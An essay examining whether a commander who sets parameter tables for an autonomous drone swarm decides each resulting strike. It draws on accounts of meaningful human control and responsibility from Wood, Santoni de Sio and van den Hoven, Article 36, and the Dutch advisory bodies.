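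In its 2022 policy on military AI, the British Ministry of Defence promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It says this could be real-time supervision, or control through setting the system's operational parameters. Under that policy, a commander who fills in the table and launches the swarm can count as the human involved in every strike that follows, even one on a radar that nobody knew about at launch.

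## Whether choosing the parameters is deciding the attacks

A commander who approves a table of target values and launches a swarm has clearly decided something, and British policy may count that as human involvement. Whether the commander has also decided on each of the strikes that follow is a different question. A short argument for yes has three premises:

1. The commander chooses the parameters.
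2. The parameters and the facts on the ground fix which strikes the swarm makes.
3. Whoever knowingly chooses a rule decides what it yields.

It follows that the commander decides each strike.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, defends a similar position with the example of a thermostat. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature without switching the heating on and off. Wood argues that a weapon extends its user's will in the same way if the user can reasonably foresee what it will do and knows how to limit where, when and against what it acts. The user need not be able to intervene after launch. Humans must set the rules (the "policy loop") but need not take part when the weapon applies them (the "firing loop"), terms Wood takes from Sean Welsh.

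Wood mainly claims that people can control such weapons. The three-premise argument goes further, because a person may control a weapon without deciding on everything it hits.

### Who sets which number

In practice, a commander chooses only some of the parameters. A likely division of the work is:

| Parameter | Who probably sets it | Does the commander see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target values | The commander, or staff acting in the commander's name | Yes |
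| Prohibited areas and collateral cap | The government and senior commanders, though the commander may tighten them | Yes |
| Identification threshold | Staff and engineers | Probably |
| Target profiles | Intelligence analysts and engineers | Only the names of the types |
| Kill probabilities | Weapons analysts and engineers | Rarely |
| Auction method and tie-breaking rule | Software designers | Hardly ever |

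The entries in the last two rows can change the allocation, as in the earlier radar example, so the first premise is only partly true.

Elands, Huizing and colleagues, researchers at the Dutch institute TNO, want to make such a division official. Legislators would set the ethical and legal goals, and the government and military authorities would add strategic goals and rules of engagement. Within those limits, the commander would write a mission goal function (their term for a utility function) that gives each goal a weight. Engineers would build a system that optimizes this function but would have no say in the goals.

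It is hard to keep engineers from having any influence on the goals. Elands and colleagues note that software can score an uncertain action by its average result or by its worst possible one. Suppose one drone is left. It has a 0.6 chance of destroying a radar worth 13, but a miss would hit a road, which subtracts 2. It has a 0.8 chance of destroying a truck worth 4 in an empty field, where a miss subtracts nothing. On average, the radar scores 13 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 7.0 and the truck 3.2, so the drone attacks the radar. In the worst case, the radar scores −2 and the truck 0, so it attacks the truck. The commander's values are the same either way, so the seemingly technical choice between the average and the worst case determines which crew the drone attacks.

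A defender of the argument can answer that the commander adopts the whole package by launching it, much as people decide things by signing documents that others wrote. An example in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supports this. People who consciously settle an important matter by tossing a coin have to answer for the outcome themselves. But they know they are tossing a coin, and a commander who has never heard of the tie-breaking rule has not adopted it in that sense. The reply therefore works only for parameters that the commander knew about and could have changed. Listing the software's defaults in plain language would extend the reply to more parameters.

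For the rest, one could say that several people chose the parameters between them. The strikes would still result from human choices, but nobody would have decided on the combination, because the designer of the tie-break did not know about the operation and the commander did not know about the tie-break.

### Sensor errors and chance

If the drones' sensor readings lead them to mistake a bus for a missile launcher, the parameters produce a strike that they would not have produced with accurate readings.

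Software sometimes applies a different rule from the one people think they chose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. If a target profile for launchers were trained on photographs taken in woodland, its actual rule might be closer to "attack vehicles among trees". A commander who approved launchers as targets would not have chosen that rule.

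For deterministic software, the premise holds if the facts include the sensor readings, faults and random numbers, because the parameters and the facts then fix the strikes. But the claim that choosing a rule decides its results must then cover every malfunction, and few people would say that the commander decided to attack the bus.

Wood replies that people control their tools, not the outcomes. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing controls the grenade, even though civilians may be inside. Wood says the same of someone who sends an autonomous weapon after tanks, knowing that it sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks. This is convincing about control, but the user in Wood's example meant to destroy tanks and accepted some risk to civilians, which is different from deciding to attack the bulldozer. The argument therefore covers, at most, strikes in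 which the rule worked as the commander understood it.

### A kind of target and this target

Suppose the commander set every parameter, the sensors made no mistakes, and the swarm struck a radar that nobody had listed as a target. The commander had decided to attack radars of this type, but it isn't obvious that the commander decided to attack this particular one.

Philosophers call a decision about whatever fits a description *de dicto*, and a decision about a particular thing *de re*. A teacher who announces that late essays will get no marks has made a *de dicto* decision, but has not decided to give Anna no marks. If Anna's essay arrives late the following week, the teacher can still learn that she was in hospital and make an exception. If software assigns the marks, Anna gets zero under the teacher's rule, even though the teacher may never have thought about her.

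The word "knowingly" is ambiguous because of this difference. If it means knowing what the rule will yield, the premise is plausible, but the evidence on foresight suggests that commanders will rarely know that. If it means only knowing what the rule is, commanders can meet the condition, but the premise then implies that the teacher decided on Anna's mark without knowing that her essay would be late.

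Before planners order an attack on a building at certain coordinates, staff can photograph it, find out who uses it and estimate how many people live next door. They can do none of this for a radar that nobody has found. A defender could correctly object that every decision relies on a description, since the planners may never have seen the building either. But the important difference is whether people could gather evidence about a known object before deciding.

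A better defence relies on the order covering every target. In Wood's example, a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. Wood argues that the weapon attacks each vehicle as a result of that wish and in accordance with it. Such an order leaves no choice between vehicles, so a separate decision about each one might seem to add nothing. The defence works for each vehicle unless seeing it would have changed the combatant's mind, as with a broken-down tank that children are playing on.

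A swarm also often has too few drones to attack every target. With three drones and 20 matching vehicles, the order is in effect to attack whichever three produce the highest score. The commander's target values put radars ahead of trucks, but the commander hasn't chosen between two radars of the same type. That choice depends on factors such as distance, the camera's view or a tie-break.

The commander can still be in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats being in control as dependent on both the goal and the system for reaching it. A commander can be in control of weakening the air defences in a valley within the hour, but not of which radar the swarm destroys first. The paper also argues that being in control cannot mean actively controlling every component all the time.

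The advance care directive used in medicine is a stronger comparison for deciding in advance. In it, people state which treatments they want or refuse in case they later become unable to decide. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons. Commanders would prepare them with experts and without time pressure, after working with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. For a swarm, they would study the varied results of many simulated runs.

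Most people would say that a patient who refused a ventilator in writing decided not to have one, even if the need arose years later. A target table is a weaker case of deciding in advance. The patient was writing about one known person, while the table covers objects its author has never heard of. A doctor also checks at the bedside that the patient's document fits the situation, but nobody can check whether the table still fits when the swarm is jammed. The comparison therefore supports Devitt's main aim, which is to keep humans responsible, better than it supports the claim that they decided on each strike.

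### Five test cases

The human role can be small even in an ordinary air strike. Merel Ekelhof's ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018) describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain. Staff have already validated the target and estimated the collateral damage, and the pilot receives the target's coordinates and aim points. The pilot flies within range and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests it, probably without seeing the compound. Still, somebody has examined that particular compound and decided to attack it.

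A swarm with a complete list would be similar. Suppose a commander approves 12 particular targets and launches eight drones, each of which attacks a different one. Every strike then hits an object that a person individually approved, but the software, not the commander, chooses which eight to attack from 495 possible sets. With 12 drones, the commander would have decided on all the strikes, and the software would only assign each drone to a target.

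An order to attack any tank in a field is almost a list of targets if reconnaissance has just found five tanks there and the drones arrive within a minute. The commander knows of each tank and could have examined the evidence about it. If the same order lasts six hours, it also covers tanks that nobody has seen yet. The commander has decided on particular tanks only in the first case. A longer order can therefore contain less of a decision about any one object, even if the target profile works equally well throughout.

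Anti-tank mines are the clearest counterexample to the idea that choosing a rule means deciding on each of its results. Suppose a soldier who knows exactly how the mines work chooses which ones to lay on a road and where to put them, and the passing traffic determines which ones explode. All three premises seem to hold, so the argument implies that the soldier decided to kill the driver of a truck that passes three weeks later. It is more natural to say that the soldier decided to blow up whatever heavy vehicle used the road. Wood mentions anti-tank mines to show that people can control a weapon without watching it, and that may be right.

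A commander orders a lieutenant to destroy any radar of a certain type north of the river. Out of radio contact, the lieutenant finds one beside tents full of wounded people, and either attacks or refuses. Most people would say that the lieutenant made that decision. Suppose the commander instead loads the same order into a swarm. Wood holds that machines only execute processes and never decide, so the commander may seem to be the only one left who could have made the decision.

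But the commander has given the same order and knows no more about that radar than before. Replacing the lieutenant with software removes the lieutenant's decision without adding to the commander's, so perhaps nobody decided to attack that particular radar.

A defender can reply that a commander who knows there will be no lieutenant would write a fuller order. It might exclude radars near tents or require the drones to circle twice before attacking. The rule would then contain some of the lieutenant's judgement. This is a good reason to count a detailed table as more of a decision than a crude one, but even a detailed table covers only the situations the commander thought of.

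**Two equal targets and a tie-break.** In the earlier tie between trucks B and C, the commander has at most decided to attack one of the two, and the software's rule picks which. This differs from a coin toss, where a person sees the result and still has to act on it. The commander may have had no reason to prefer either truck, but the bids reflect only the features that someone gave a number, and those may not include whether the driver of truck B is trying to surrender.

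### What accounts of human control imply for a value table

Much of the debate about these weapons uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) say the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" makes dialogue easier. The main accounts of meaningful human control treat a value table very differently.

#### Goal functions

Elands and colleagues treat writing the goal function as the central act of control. They say that an intelligent system should make the decisions qualified people would make in the same situation, given enough time and information, and must never change its own goals. On their account, a value table is a proper means of control if the right authorities set its parts and others can inspect them. Their criticism of current practice is fair, since commanders often leave the links between actions, effects and goals unstated, and a goal function makes those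 links explicit.

The proposal also lets the commander approve or veto the system's chosen plan before the system acts on it. A commander could do this before launch for targets that staff had already found, but a jammed swarm could not submit a new plan for approval. People who override the system may have to justify themselves to the courts, so the proposal could also discourage commanders from using the veto.

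Comparing a swarm's choices with what qualified people would do is a useful test, but even when the two match, no person has made the decision. A goal function is also hard to write. Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, in *Telling autonomous systems what to do*, list as their first challenge that autonomous machines cannot yet handle failures and unexpected situations. Aliman and Kester add that morality depends on context, which is a major problem for anyone trying to give a system moral limits. Kester is also one of the TNO researchers, so supporters of goal functions acknowledge these difficulties. Elands and colleagues say that their claims still need scientific validation, and suggest hard-coding some rules of engagement as red lines, even if this makes some results less useful.

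#### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the system should behave differently when they are. The second, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it might do and that others may hold them responsible for it.

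They adapted these conditions from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. The people whose reasons count can be designers, legislators or policymakers as well as operators.

Under the first condition, a value table has to contain the features that matter morally where the swarm will fly. A table with entries for radars, trucks and distance might be enough over open sea, but not in a town where a crew may be surrendering. Planners can therefore improve control by adding entries or by restricting where the swarm operates. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged that the robots of the time could not meet this condition in complex, changing surroundings.

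An entry meets the second condition only if someone who understands its effect on the allocation also expects to answer for that effect. A value of 14, for example, passes if the commander knows what it does to the allocation and expects to answer for it.

Wood objects that the law has never required weapons to respond to moral reasons, and that a user controls a thermostat even though it cannot detect that a visitor is ill and needs a warmer room. The objection shows that control, in the ordinary sense of the word, is possible without tracking. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the kind of control that supports moral responsibility, and it is reasonable to expect more of a weapon than of a thermostat.

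Neither condition requires a person to decide on each strike shortly before it happens. A swarm could meet both and still attack a radar that nobody had considered individually. The conditions also don't guarantee good behaviour. In their view, a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it.

#### Control over individual attacks

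Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 (2016) argues, in a background paper for a UN meeting in Geneva that year, that humans must make a legal judgement about an attack on a specific military objective, in the circumstances at the time. It says that programming this ability into a machine would be "an abrogation of human legal agency". On this view, people cannot make the judgement in advance by filling in a table, however accurate its numbers are.

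A value table can still allocate drones within an attack that a human has judged. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, provided that it is limited in space, time or concept. Suppose a commander sees six tanks by a bridge and judges that attacking them now would be lawful. The swarm could then use its table to divide its drones among the six. It would need a new human judgement before attacking a radar that it found 20 kilometres away.

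Wood calls this kind of requirement a disguised ban because it would rule out automatic missile defences. It might also rule out weapons that split into several warheads, if each hit counted as an attack. The warhead objection does not apply to the 2016 paper, which explicitly allows several strikes in one attack. The missile defence objection is more serious, although a ship's defence against one salvo might also count as a single attack.

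Heather Roff, who developed the idea with Moyes, writes for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that his arguments never required physical control over a weapon. She describes human control more broadly, as the structures people create to manage war.

The permitted size of an attack remains the weak point. Article 36 fears that, with greater autonomy, the word "attack" will come to cover whole operations, and that a favourable judgement of an operation overall could hide unlawful strikes within it. It argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer time always means less control. It sets no maximum for either, so two armies could accept the principle and load very different parameter tables.

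#### Control through the targeting process

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) is by AIV and CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on international affairs and international law respectively. They wrote that any evaluation of human control should cover the entire targeting process, which they call the wider loop, and contrasted this with Article 36's focus on individual attacks. In their view, human control depended on an informed human judgement that the weapon could be trusted to select targets in a given setting. The commander should be able to foresee what might happen, but need not foresee exactly what will. They added that people have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area since the invention of the catapult.

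Ekelhof reaches a similar position from the F-16 example. Military organisations distribute control among people who choose objectives, approve targets, estimate harm and fly aircraft, so there may be no single ultimate decision. On this view, a value table is one product of that process. An examiner would ask who set the entries, what evidence they used, who tested the result and who approved the launch.

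Treating control as distributed among many people is more realistic than looking only at who fires the weapon. But in Ekelhof's example, someone in the process had reviewed the particular compound. If a swarm finds a new radar after losing its link, nobody in the process has reviewed that radar. Distributed control explains how a pilot can attack lawfully without knowing much about the target, but it doesn't show that someone else in the process decided to attack an object none of them knew about.

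The Dutch bodies later became stricter. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022) calls for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for human control of semi-autonomous weapons at every stage from design to deployment. It says that fully autonomous weapons "that self-learn rules" and attack without human involvement or the possibility of intervention cannot comply with existing law. It is not clear whether the ban would cover a jammed swarm with a fixed table, since the swarm does not learn its own rules but nobody can intervene.

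The 2022 report also distinguishes between making a decision and implementing it. This distinction would support the three-premise argument if launching the swarm were the decision and the strikes only implemented it. That description is fair when the commander has listed the targets. But when the order leaves open which of several radars to attack, choosing one is part of making the decision.

### Responsibility without a decision

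People can be responsible for a death that they never decided to cause. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. The driver may have been incapable of sensible decisions at the time, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink and drive. In the same way, a commander who launches a swarm over a busy road with a loose identification threshold may be responsible if the swarm kills people on a bus, even though the commander never decided to attack the bus.

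They also recall a philosophical case in which a captain threatens to shoot all the prisoners unless a man called Jim selects one for execution. The philosopher Frances Kamm holds the captain responsible for that prisoner's death, even though Jim made the selection, because the captain created the choice. A commander who sends one drone against two equal trucks also creates a choice and leaves its outcome to something else, although a lawful order in war otherwise differs from the captain's threat.

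Wood writes that the people whose will such systems extend remain "authors of all outcomes". This may well be right if it means that they must answer for the outcomes, provided that they understood the weapon. But the bulldozer and the tie-break are counterexamples to the claim that they decided on every outcome.

Criminal law can also hold commanders responsible for launching a weapon rather than for choosing each target. As AIV and CAVV explained in 2015, a commander who accepts a substantial risk that a weapon will malfunction and cause a serious violation may be acting recklessly. They thought this would make commanders cautious with complex weapons whose behaviour they could not foresee. The separate doctrine of command responsibility punishes superiors for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It does not make a commander liable for what a weapon does, because a weapon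 is not a subordinate and cannot be punished.

Devitt lists four conditions for responsibility: the freedom to decide, knowledge, the ability to act and reasonable foresight of the consequences. A commander may therefore be blameless for a strike on a civilian lorry if the maker misled them about the error rate. An officer who approves an attack on a particular building because of forged intelligence can also be blameless, even though they decided on the target.

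Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how responsibility can disappear even when nobody means any harm. In a swarm, the programmers might know that the cameras confuse bulldozers with tanks, but assume that commanders will keep the drones away from farms. The commander might expect to answer for the launch, but believe that the cameras are reliable. Nobody passes the tracing test, because nobody both understands the danger and feels responsible for it. Responsibility might still trace back to whoever put an untrained commander in charge, so better training and clearer duties could close some of these gaps without having a human approve each strike.

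A state could also be responsible when no individual is at fault. In 2022, AIV and CAVV suggested that countries consider strict state responsibility for these weapons, particularly for technical failures. Damage alone would then make the state responsible, even if it had taken all due care. If a swarm destroyed a civilian lorry because of an undetectable fault, the victims' families would not have to show that anyone had been careless or had decided to attack it.
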